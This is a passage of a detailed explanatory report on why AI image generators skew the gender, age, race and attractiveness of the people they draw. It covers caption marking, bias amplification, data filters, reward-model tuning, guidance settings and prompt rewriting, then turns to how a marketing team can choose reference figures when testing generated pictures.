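| Unmarked | 280 | 32 | 10% |

A generator that exactly matched the gender split in the pictures with unmarked captions would draw women in about 10% of its pictures for "a mechanic", half their share of the collection. The other 68 pictures of women mainly affect what it draws when a prompt includes the word "female". In an occupation with few men, captions such as "male nurse" would make the default even more female.

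The same habit probably affects other attributes, though the evidence is thinner. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) suggests that captions may not mention that someone is white because people treat whiteness as the norm. If so, images whose captions don't mention race show a larger share of white people than the collection as a whole. Web pages may also be more likely to mention a wheelchair than its absence, which would fit the finding that image generators seldom draw one unless asked.

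Marking may explain less of the age default. Seshadri and colleagues quote a training caption that describes a "smiling young female mechanic", so captions can state youth as well as old age.

### Bias amplification

Anyone who compared the generator's 10% with the collection's 20% would conclude that the model had exaggerated the skew. *Bias amplification* is a skew that is larger in the output than in the comparable training data. Seshadri and colleagues calculate it for each occupation as

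amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a distance from an even split, so the formula works for occupations that lean either way. It doesn't work when the training images lean toward one gender and the output toward the other, and the researchers left such cases out.

In the main example, women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. This gives an amplification of 15 points, measured as the added distance from an even split (|10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15). But the 25% combines two sets of training images. Women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompt didn't state a gender either, and compared with the second set, the amplification is zero.

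Across all the occupations, the researchers generated 500 images for each of four prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average amplification depended on which training captions they used for comparison:

| Training captions | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Unmarked captions only | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
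| Unmarked captions worded most like the prompt | 4.35 |

Wording matters because one word can refer to several kinds of people. In training captions, the people called "president" included the heads of a charity, a cricket board and a local business association. The prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced images of national leaders, often American ones, so the training pictures that match those images are official portraits.

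About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing short prompts with captions of a different kind. The remaining amplification, 4.35 points, varied by prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in the same occupation, which needs another explanation.

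When the training captions themselves were used as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for only the captions that didn't state a gender. When a caption did state a gender, the generated person's gender matched that of the person in the training picture 98% of the time. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model hadn't simply memorised the originals.

A report that a model "amplifies bias" is hard to interpret unless it states what the model's output was compared with. Many audits compare output with labour statistics, which shows how the pictures differ from the workforce but not whether they are more biased than the training data.

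### Places and languages

Captions often leave out the location as well. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, cars and kitchens, in three large English-language collections. They used a language model to identify the country when a caption gave enough information, and a classifier to remove pictures that didn't show the subject.

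The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions with a location. Africa accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy (a correlation of 0.82). In the largest of the three collections, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

These figures cover less than half of the captions, because the rest gave no location. In the largest collection, 83% of kitchen captions and 85% of living-room captions gave none. A prompt for "a kitchen" relies mostly on those pictures, and the study has no data on where they were taken. If web pages mention a kitchen's country mainly when it is foreign to the expected reader, the kitchens with no stated location could be even more American and British than the others. That is a guess by analogy with gender, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to check it.

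The regions shown in a collection's pictures depend heavily on the language of the captions. South America's share was 1.8% with English captions and 26% with Spanish ones, and Japan was the most common country with Japanese captions. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore loses many pictures of other regions. LAION kept only English captions in the collection that Stability AI used to train its earliest Stable Diffusion models. But caption language doesn't explain everything, since three of the four Chinese models in the previous section produced a higher share of white people when prompted in Chinese.

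More pictures of a country don't necessarily show a wider range of life there. Norway appeared more often than Mexico in the largest collection, but its pictures were less varied and mainly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. That default might suit a holiday company, but a model would have fewer relevant examples for a bank that wanted pictures of Norwegian customers.

### What data filters remove

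Developers discard many of the images they collect, and their filters can change who appears in the rest. OpenAI found this while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. It trained two versions of an earlier model with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women, while the other generated almost only men. Because only the data differed, this is stronger evidence that data shapes defaults than a correlation would be.

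The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters might themselves be biased. But those cuts would turn an even split into one with 48% women (86 of every 180 remaining mentions), far too small a change to explain the CEOs. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the filters removed more pictures of women in business or the network exaggerated the difference.

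To correct this, the company gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had removed most. Its example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, cats make up two-thirds of what remains, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. This weighting reduced the changes for "woman" and "man" to about 1%. The method restores the original mix, including any skew it already had.

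Another common filter uses CLIP, the image-matching program, to remove pictures that don't seem to fit their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this filter on DataComp, another large web collection. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions, and it often removed a larger share of the data about groups that were already scarce. It also kept stock photographs at higher rates. Stock photography for advertisers tends to feature young, good-looking models, so this could contribute to the defaults for age and attractiveness, although the study didn't test that.

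Filters for visual appeal can favour pictures of women. Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is. LAION used it to select the training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. Researchers often treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for high quality. Images were more likely than average to reach it if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Among the images that reached it, 15,706 had captions that mentioned women, 20 had captions that mentioned lesbians and none had captions that mentioned non-binary people.

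The ratings behind the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor also gave its highest scores to realistic pictures by Western and Japanese artists. Filtering with it may therefore raise women's share of the data but narrow the kinds of pictures they appear in. If a developer says only that it "filtered the data", readers can't tell whether the filters raised or lowered women's share.

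### Generated images in later training data

Some of the AI-made pictures now on the web will end up in future training collections. Whether this strengthens defaults with each generation of models depends on how faithfully the generators copy their data. For example, women appear in 10% of the 312 pictures of mechanics with unmarked captions. Suppose 100 generated pictures captioned "mechanic" are added. If the generator copies the existing mix, 10 of the new pictures show women, and the share stays at 10%. If it draws women only 5% of the time, the share drops to 9%, and the next model is trained on that lower share.

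In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) took a collection of 2.8 million captioned images and replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures with ones that Stable Diffusion had made from the same captions. They then trained a program like CLIP on each version and tested how well it found pictures of different groups. As the proportion of generated images rose, the gap between men and women narrowed in one test, the gap between age groups widened, and the gap between skin tones stayed about the same. Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

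The researchers also trained two image-captioning programs. One program's skin-tone bias score rose from 1.1 when trained on real images to 3.1 when trained only on generated ones, but the other showed no such increase.

This is only weak evidence that generators are safe from the effect, because the programs in the study match or describe images rather than generate them. Blurred faces, which hid people's gender and age, may explain some of the narrower gaps, and Chen and colleagues warn that later generators may not have that flaw. The experiment also used full training captions as prompts, the condition under which Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification. Marketing teams usually write much shorter prompts, so the pictures they publish could be more skewed than the ones in this test.

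### How much the data explains

Girrbach and colleagues tested how well the training data predicts a model's gender bias. They used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained it, ignoring pictures that showed both men and women. They compared this with the share of women in 100 images that Stable Diffusion generated for the same word. For CLIP, which doesn't generate images, they measured how much more closely it matched each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

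A straight-line fit accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in gender bias in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For CLIP, it accounted for 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures. The researchers summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias. Their test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

The 60–70% figure describes differences between words, such as whether "sailor" produces more men than "client". It doesn't mean that data causes 60–70% of the skew in any one set of pictures. A model can amplify the skew a lot even when the data predicts the differences between words well. Suppose women's shares for three words were 10%, 20% and 30% in the data and 5%, 10% and 15% in the output. A straight line would fit these points perfectly, so the data would explain 100% of the variation, even though the model had halved the share of women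 for each word.

Similarly, causes outside the data don't account for all of the unexplained 30–40%. Some of it may come from indirect links, where a word often appears beside another with a strong gender association. The count also combined marked and unmarked captions, which predict different results for a plain prompt. Stable Diffusion's training images came from a later LAION collection, so the comparison was only approximate. Curved fits improved the prediction by only one to three points, which suggests that the straight line wasn't the main limitation.

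Another possible source is the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. Early Stable Diffusion models used CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP's training data isn't public. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the encoder's effect from that of Stable Diffusion's own training images.

The same training data can lead to different defaults depending on the wording of the prompt. In Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), the published version of the amplification study, women appeared in 9.4% of the images for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% of those for "A photo of an attorney at work". You couldn't predict both numbers from a single count of attorneys in the training data.

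Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed the settings for generating images but not the trained model. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait photo of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of denoising steps increased, so women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. They also trained a model on a dataset of coloured digits whose exact mix they knew. Its output was less skewed than the data at some settings and more skewed at others.

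A model can also lose variety that its training data contains. Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.3 for pictures of common subjects in named countries, and found that real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. The model's pictures of cars in India tended to show old, run-down cars, although the training pictures showed many kinds.

Most of this research depends on public data, and the developers of leading commercial products don't publish theirs. Stability AI named its sources for early versions of Stable Diffusion but now discloses little. Taylor and colleagues quote it describing the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". For the two commercial generators whose people were 96% white, outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the skew came from the training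 images, the filters or later tuning with reward models, which score pictures and often learn from people's preferences.

Basu and colleagues expect some overlap between closed and public collections, so similar skews are a reasonable guess. But a developer could also have licensed stock archives, reweighted its images or used software to rewrite the captions. Rewriting could make a particularly large difference, because if the new captions stated everyone's apparent gender and age, few people would remain unmarked, and nobody could use the old captions to predict the default for a plain prompt.

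A supplier's claim that its training data is balanced is also hard to assess without knowing how the images are captioned. If the marking rates for mechanics applied to a collection of 500 men and 500 women, the unmarked captions would cover 350 men and 160 women. A model that reproduced the proportions in the unmarked captions would draw women only 31% of the time, even though the whole collection was balanced.

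## How tuning and product settings narrow the output

A generator's defaults come only partly from its training images. Many developers adjust the trained model so that people like its pictures more, and the finished product may add settings and hidden text. Any of these can change who appears in the pictures, even if nobody intended it.

### How a reward model learns and where it acts

A *reward model* is a program that scores an image, usually for how well it matches its prompt, how good it looks, or both. Many reward models learn from people's choices. Raters see two or more generated images for the same prompt and pick or rank them. Training then adjusts the program until the preferred images tend to score higher. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

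chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The people who judged images for three widely used reward models had different instructions. PickScore's training data came from a web app whose users typed a prompt and clicked the image they liked better. ImageReward's raters judged how well each image matched the prompt, how realistic it was and whether it was harmless, and then ranked the images. The raters for HPS (Human Preference Score) ranked images by quality and by how well they matched prompts that a language model had edited, partly to remove bias.

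These raters' choices can teach a program to favor one group of people over another, even though nobody asked the raters to compare groups. Suppose that when two images show otherwise similar customers, raters pick the one with the younger customer 60% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score that image 0.41 points higher. Software that always keeps the higher-scoring image would then pick the younger customer every time.

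Developers use reward models at three points:

- **Filtering data.** The developer removes low-scoring images before training, as LAION did with its aesthetics predictor.
- **Tuning the generator.** The model makes images, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely.
- **Picking the best of several.** The product makes a few images for each request and shows the one with the highest score.

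A product that generates four pictures and shows only the one a reward model scores highest can greatly narrow the output without any change to the generator. Suppose one in five of the generator's pictures shows a customer over 60. Picking one of the four at random keeps that share at 20%. If the reward model always scores younger people higher, an older customer appears only when all four pictures show one, or about once in 625 requests (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). In practice, lighting, composition and errors also affect the scores, so the real loss would be smaller.

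### Optimising images for a higher score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the person in a picture when software pursues a higher score. They used a method called ReNO, which changes the random noise that a picture starts from and leaves the generator alone. The test had four steps:

1. The researchers generated reference pictures from detailed prompts, such as one for an Asian female doctor. They covered 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders.
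2. They searched for starting noise that produced a similar person when the prompt specified only a doctor working in a hospital.
3. Software adjusted that noise up to 100 times to raise the reward model's score, using the same short prompt.
4. Another program classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

With HPS, 89% of the people who weren't initially classed as white were classed as white afterwards. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, which can also serve as a reward model. For Black people, the figure was over 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. People who started out white nearly always stayed white. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

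The direction of the change seems to come from the reward models, because when the researchers ran the method in reverse, to lower the score, people who weren't white mostly stayed that way. The size of the change may partly reflect the unusual starting noise. The researchers had to search for that noise because the generators seldom drew such people from a plain prompt, so almost any disturbance might have sent the picture back to the default.

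The experiment optimised single images in three open one-step models (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α). It did not test any commercial product. Tuning a generator with HPS wouldn't necessarily make 89% of the people it depicts white.

The same study tested whether optimising images with reward models sexualises the people in them. For full-body prompts such as a woman riding a bike, optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This could be one reason a sportswear company's pictures of women keep turning out more revealing than the company requested.

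To find out why the people changed, Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was negative, such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Their scores therefore don't simply reflect a link between white people and praise. VQAScore, which uses another model to check whether an image shows what the text describes, ranked white people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones, which is consistent with such a link.

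Occupations produced the largest gender gaps in the reward models' scores. Men generally scored higher for jobs that mostly men do in the US, and women for jobs that mostly women do. But men also scored higher for many jobs that mostly women do, and women had no equivalent advantage. The gaps were smaller in pictures that included uniforms and workplaces than in plain faces, perhaps because those pictures gave more evidence of the occupation. Some matched images also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, which makes any single comparison unreliable, but the pattern appeared across several image sets.

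### The preference for attractive faces

Reward models may learn to favour attractive people because raters confuse a good-looking person with a good picture. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, recruited 51 people to test this and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces and, after ranking each set, rated its faces for attractiveness. The researchers presented all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people.

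Comparing only the two real photographs in each set largely removes differences in generation quality. Participants still tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when the instructions asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and, more strongly, when they asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Ranking a face highly could also have led participants to rate it as more attractive afterwards, which may explain some of the link.

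To estimate how much attractiveness matters in a ranking, the researchers used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard, in which images gain or lose points by winning or losing comparisons. When they paired attractive AI-made faces with less attractive real ones, the AI-made faces finished 124 points ahead, which on the standard scale for such ratings means winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. A marketer who chooses a generator by its leaderboard position may therefore be choosing partly for attractive faces.

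Mannering and colleagues then tested five reward models trained on human preferences. They used editing software to alter 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. In four of the models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, ranging from 0.49 in MPS to 0.68 in HPSv2.1. In the fifth, ImageReward, it came fourth, at 0.30, perhaps because ImageReward's instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlations for CLIP or the LAION aesthetics predictor, neither of which had learned from human preferences.

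Editing a face to look younger also raised PickScore's score (a correlation of 0.56), and making it "chubby", the image collection's label, lowered HPSv2.1's (−0.58). Preference tuning could therefore make people in generated images slimmer as well as younger, though the editing software may have changed more than one attribute at once. HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs, also gave higher scores to attractive people in two collections of unedited photographs (a correlation of 0.35 in both).

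The researchers also used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 scores of new pictures. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces, as estimated by software, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The higher-scoring pictures followed the prompt less well. In a smaller test of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Every face was classed as white before and after, so this test couldn't detect a change in race.

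ReNO works on one picture at a time, but Mannering and colleagues also tuned two generators, which is closer to what developers do. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a small face generator with PickScore. In both, the faces became more attractive, younger and more female. In the small generator, faces that weren't white often became white.

Of the 18 leading open-weight models on the LMArena leaderboard in August 2026, ten had gone through some kind of preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Tuning is therefore a plausible reason why generated faces are more attractive than real ones, but it can't be the only cause of the usual defaults. Qwen-Image is among the ten, yet it drew mostly men for a plain prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is among the three without tuning, and its smaller relative, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, drew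 almost nobody over 40. A model can evidently default strongly to young people without this kind of tuning.

### The same effect in video

Video generators provide the best evidence that the choice of reward model matters. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tuned one video generator separately with three reward models. Their prompts described people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or fishing, without specifying a gender. Converted from the paper's scores, the results were:

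| Version of the video generator | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% |

Tuning with HPSv2.0 made the male default stronger, while tuning with HPSv2.1, another version of the same reward model, made it much weaker. This matched the reward models' own scores for still images, which strongly favoured men under HPSv2.0 and slightly favoured women under HPSv2.1 and PickScore. So tuning doesn't always make a skew worse, and a buyer who reads "tuned on human preferences" in a product's documentation can't tell from that which way its defaults moved.

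Cai and colleagues also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs of images, each pair showing a man in one image and a woman in the other, doing the same activity. The first model's labels always marked the man's image as preferred, and the second's always marked the woman's. Tuning with the first model raised the share of men to 98%. Tuning with the second lowered it to 65%, which still left men in the majority. Because the labels were the only intended difference, this is strong evidence that preferences in the training data affect who appears.

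The raters' real choices may have favoured white people too. White people accounted for 43% of the preferences in the data behind HPSv2.0 and 40% in PickScore's, the largest share among the seven groups, but this may partly reflect how many of the available images showed them. The study's scores for ethnicity after tuning are hard to use because several are lower than its own formula allows.

Tuning also made people's appearance more consistent within each video. Before tuning, the labeling software assigned the same ethnicity in every sampled frame for 57% of the videos, compared with 83% after tuning with HPSv2.1. This helps advertisers, who don't want a customer's face to change halfway through. But it also removes a visible sign of uncertainty in the model's output, so a reviewer may be less likely to notice a skew.

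### Sampling settings

The settings used to generate a picture can also change how varied the people are. One of the most important is the *guidance scale*, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Software then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

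When w is 0, the software uses the ordinary estimate. A higher w usually gives clearer pictures that match the prompt better, but it also makes them more typical of the prompt.

Suppose women make up 20% of the mechanics a model draws without guidance, and 50% of the people it draws without a prompt. In an idealised calculation, setting the guidance weight w to 1 squares each gender's share of mechanics and divides the result by that gender's share without a prompt. That gives 0.08 for women (0.2² ÷ 0.5) and 1.28 for men (0.8² ÷ 0.5), so women would make up about 6% of the mechanics. Real systems apply guidance over many steps and won't match this figure exactly, but the example shows how a setting meant to improve images can remove most of a minority from them.

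Roos and colleagues found this effect in their coloured-digit models and in a small model trained on faces. Nearly all the young people in the training faces were women, and nearly all the old people were men. The share of generated pictures that followed those patterns rose with the guidance scale.

In the digit tests, adding more fresh noise during generation increased the skew, so more randomness didn't necessarily produce more variety. The researchers suggest that each addition gives a picture another chance to switch to the common type, and that pictures rarely switch back.

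When Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images of lawyers, the share of men kept rising with the number of steps, even after the quality score had levelled off. Using fewer steps might therefore give developers more varied people with little loss of quality. But the quality score came from HPSv2, so it may depend on who is in the picture. Changing the settings reduced the skew in these experiments but did not remove it.

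Users of commercial products often can't adjust these settings. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, which covers the GPT Image 2.5 models, lists quality, size, format and compression as the ways to customise output. It isn't clear whether "quality" affects who appears, so a tester should keep it fixed, preferably at the level the marketing team uses.

### Prompts that the product rewrites

A language model may rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. In the taxi driver example, the rewrite made the driver a man. Rewriting can narrow the output if the language model tends to describe the same kind of person. It can also widen the output, and some developers use it for that purpose.

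When a chat model calls OpenAI's image tool, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", according to OpenAI's *Image generation* page. Developers can read the revised prompt in the `revised_prompt` field. In OpenAI's example, the revision added the words "cute and friendly" and a "heartwarming style" to a request for a cat hugging an otter. Similar additions to a prompt about a customer might affect the person's age or gender, given how much mood words can change the people in a picture.

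Developers can also send a prompt straight to the image model, but it is less clear whether the prompt is rewritten in that case. The reference page for OpenAI's *Images* interface lists `revised_prompt` as an optional field. The docs.rs documentation for *openai-client-base 0.13.0*, an independent programming library, describes the field as available only for DALL·E 3. An empty field therefore doesn't prove that the image model received the prompt unchanged.

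Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that a language model adds detail to each Imagen prompt by default. Developers can turn this off by setting `enhancePrompt` to false, but Google warns that doing so may reduce image quality. The system returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so a tester who uses a long, realistic brief may not see what was added.

In Google's example, two pictures requested together have two different rewritten prompts. If a tester requests 100 pictures with one prompt, the rewriter could therefore produce 100 different versions of it, and the variety in the pictures would reflect the rewriter as well as the image model. Google Cloud lists Imagen 4 Fast, the generator that over-represented white people most in the comparison with US census data, among the versions with the rewriter on by default. Unless the tester has turned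 the rewriter off, results for Imagen 4 Fast reflect both the rewriter and the image model.

According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page, customers can't disable or customise the rewriting of DALL·E 3 prompts on its Azure service. The rewritten text can vary even when the original prompt stays the same.

Adobe's public statements about its Firefly generator are older and less specific. When Firefly launched, Popular Science's *Adobe built its Firefly AI art generator to avoid bias* reported that Adobe had designed it to generate people of different ages, genders and ethnicities by default. In conference slides, Li (2024), from Adobe, mentions "increasing variety during prompt inference" and different strategies for different regions, but doesn't explain how either works. If Firefly still adjusts the people it depicts by region, a test run in London may not predict what a colleague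 in Istanbul will get from the same prompt.

Firefly can also remove words from a prompt. Adobe Design's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* shows the message users see when it has dropped one or more words and generated pictures from the rest. If a dropped word described the customer, the prompt is less specific than the tester intended. Testers need to count pictures with this message separately.

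### What a tester can infer from the product alone

A test of a finished product measures the combined effect of its training data, tuning, settings and prompt rewriting. It can show which people the product tends to draw for a given prompt, which is what a marketing team needs to know before using the pictures, but it usually can't identify the cause. If a product draws only attractive people in their twenties, the cause may be a reward model or stock photographs in the training data.

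Rewritten prompts are the main exception, because a tester can sometimes read them. Suppose a tester requests 100 pictures of "a customer enjoying breakfast" and saves the rewritten text for each:

| Rewritten prompt | Pictures | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a woman | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Mentions a man | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Doesn't mention gender | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

In a hypothetical example, women appear in 65% of the pictures, but the image model produces women and men equally often when the rewritten prompt doesn't specify gender, so the skew comes from the prompt rewriter. This comparison is imperfect because a rewritten prompt can imply a gender without stating one, for example by mentioning a beard or a floral dress.

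A stronger test, where the product allows it, is to generate two large batches from the same prompt, one with rewriting on and one with it off. A clear difference between the batches shows that rewriting affects the result. If there is no difference, the cause lies elsewhere, or the product still changes the prompt in a way the switch doesn't control.

A chat app and a direct connection to the same image model can handle a prompt differently, so a test through one may not apply to the other. The tester should use the same route as the team and record the model version, settings, date and account region with the results. A company could also change its prompt rewriter or how it chooses between images without renaming the model, so an unchanged version number is weak evidence that the defaults found in an earlier test still apply.

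It is useful to ask a supplier whether the product rewrites prompts, whether it makes several images and shows only the best, and whether it treats regions differently, because users can't tell this from the pictures. Asking whether the developer tuned the model on human preferences is less useful, unless the supplier can also provide counts of the people the model drew before and after tuning.

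## Choosing a comparison and writing the test prompts

If women appear in 62% of a campaign's pictures, that could be too many, too few or about right. A tester can only judge by comparing that figure with the share women should have. The full set of these shares, one for each group, is the *reference distribution*.

Suppose Tidewell, an invented British company, sells a kitchen cleaning spray. It generates 200 pictures from its campaign briefs, each showing one customer. Women appear in 124 of them (62%), and people who look 60 or over appear in 28 (14%). Tidewell has decided that a share passes if it is within 10 percentage points of the reference. With invented reference figures, the results are:

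| Comparison | Women | Result | 60 or over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (two genders, four age bands) | 50% | Fail | 25% | Fail |
| National adult population | 51% | Fail | 31% | Fail |
| Current customers | 66% | Pass | 16% | Pass |
| Intended customers | 55% | Pass | 30% | Fail |
| The brand's own target | 50% | Fail | 20% | Pass |

The pictures are the same in every row. Tidewell could truthfully say that they match its customers, while a critic could point out, also truthfully, that older people appear in them at less than half their share of the population.

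### The case for and against each comparison

A tester can use equal shares without any data, even for a prompt such as "a friendly person", for which no statistics exist. But equal shares don't reflect who buys the product or lives in the country. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* criticises the habit of calling any gender split that isn't exactly equal "biased". The target also depends on how the tester groups people. The target share of Tidewell's customers aged 60 or over is half with two age bands, but only a quarter with four.

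National population figures are public, and a company can't easily manipulate them in its own favour. The tester still has to choose the country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's output matched the US census poorly, but Mucher and colleagues note that it looked more like the world's population, which has a much larger share of Asian people. A campaign that runs in several countries may need several reference populations.

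The categories have to match too. Official statistics usually report race or ethnicity, while many audits measure skin tone, and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. For this reason, *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) did not score skin tones in the generated images against the racial statistics it used to steer the generator.

Current customers are a flawed comparison for pictures of customers because past advertising helped determine who they are. If only 16% of Tidewell's customers are 60 or over, one reason may be that its advertisements have never shown anyone that age, and matching the figure would continue the pattern. Using intended customers avoids this problem, provided the company has defined them in its marketing plan. Many companies also have no data on their current customers' ethnicity or disabilities.

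Customers and the local population can differ a lot. In the German forum post *alle fotos mit personen enthalten zumeist farbige menschen*, itsf999 (2025) complained that pictures from Adobe's Firefly generator mostly showed people of colour, although 99% of the customers for the work were white. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly uses a person's location to show ethnicities similar to those in the region. The user gave no count, so we can't tell from the thread whether Firefly matched the region. The user was comparing the pictures with the customers and the employee was comparing them with the regional population, but neither said so.

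Workforce figures apply only to prompts that name an occupation, so Tidewell's table has no row for them. A common source for the US is the Bureau of Labor Statistics table of workers by detailed occupation, sex, race and ethnicity. *FairImagen* (2025), a study of how to reduce skew in generated images, cites it. Generated images often differ widely from these figures. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, mentions a 2023 audit in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figures.

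A match with the workforce can still be a poor result. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a generator that drew one Black lawyer in 20 would be accurate but would also repeat a history of exclusion. All three generators they tested came fairly close to the census for "software developer", so they drew few Black or Hispanic people.

Some available statistics make bad targets. Nizam and Davis refused to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" or poverty rates for "someone struggling financially", because such figures reflect policing and other systemic causes. They used equal shares of six skin types instead. A bank that advertises help with debt would face the same choice.

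A brand can also set its own target. Tidewell might want more older customers in its pictures than it has now, but fewer than in the population. It might even overrepresent a group. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, quote a suggestion that advertisements could do this temporarily to make people aware of discrimination. The danger is that a company picks a target its generator already meets. Nizam and Davis add that people could use their own target to exclude a group.

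### Who decides

Nizam and Davis's system makes the user declare a target first, then measures how far the pictures are from it. The target can be equal shares, statistics for a country or the world, or any other figures, and Nizam and Davis don't try to say which is right. If the user wants statistics, a language model supplies them, with sources and a confidence score. In the paper's example, the model's figures for a doctor were 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.

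When the target and the labels use the same categories, the distance between them is:

alignment error = sum over all groups of (share in the pictures − target share)²

Suppose 70% of the people in a set have light skin, 20% medium and 10% dark. The error is about 0.21 against a target of equal thirds, but 0.005 against a declared target of 75%, 15% and 10%. A low score therefore means little unless the target is published next to it.

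Declaring a target is better than silently assuming one, because others can see the choice. It doesn't settle who in a company should choose, and the language model's statistics may be wrong. A tester who uses figures like these should check the original source rather than rely on the confidence score, which comes from the same model.

Another option is to ask the people who will see the pictures. Richter and colleagues asked 719 people in the US to estimate the gender split in six categories, including CEOs, firefighters and nurses. Each participant then saw 11 AI-made images of ten people from one category, showing from zero to ten women, and judged which split was appropriate. About 26% chose exactly the split they had estimated, and many others chose one close to it. Only 5% chose an equal split when they believed the real one was unequal, while 14% chose only the majority gender.

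However, these participants were matching their own guesses. On average they thought 80% of CEOs were men, whereas the paper puts the figure at about 90% for the largest US companies. Pictures based on real statistics could still look wrong to them.

Equal shares were more popular in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025). When 533 people had to choose a policy for how generators should show men and women in occupations, 44% chose accuracy, 32% chose equal shares, 18% said it didn't matter, and 4% wanted pictures that went against the stereotype. The difference may come from the method, since these participants read named policies instead of picking from a row of pictures. Women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures mostly preferred equal shares, while men's preferences didn't shift. A brand's audience survey could therefore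 get different answers depending on which pictures people see first.

Both studies dealt only with gender, and neither tested advertisements. Richter and colleagues also stress that what users prefer doesn't determine what is right.

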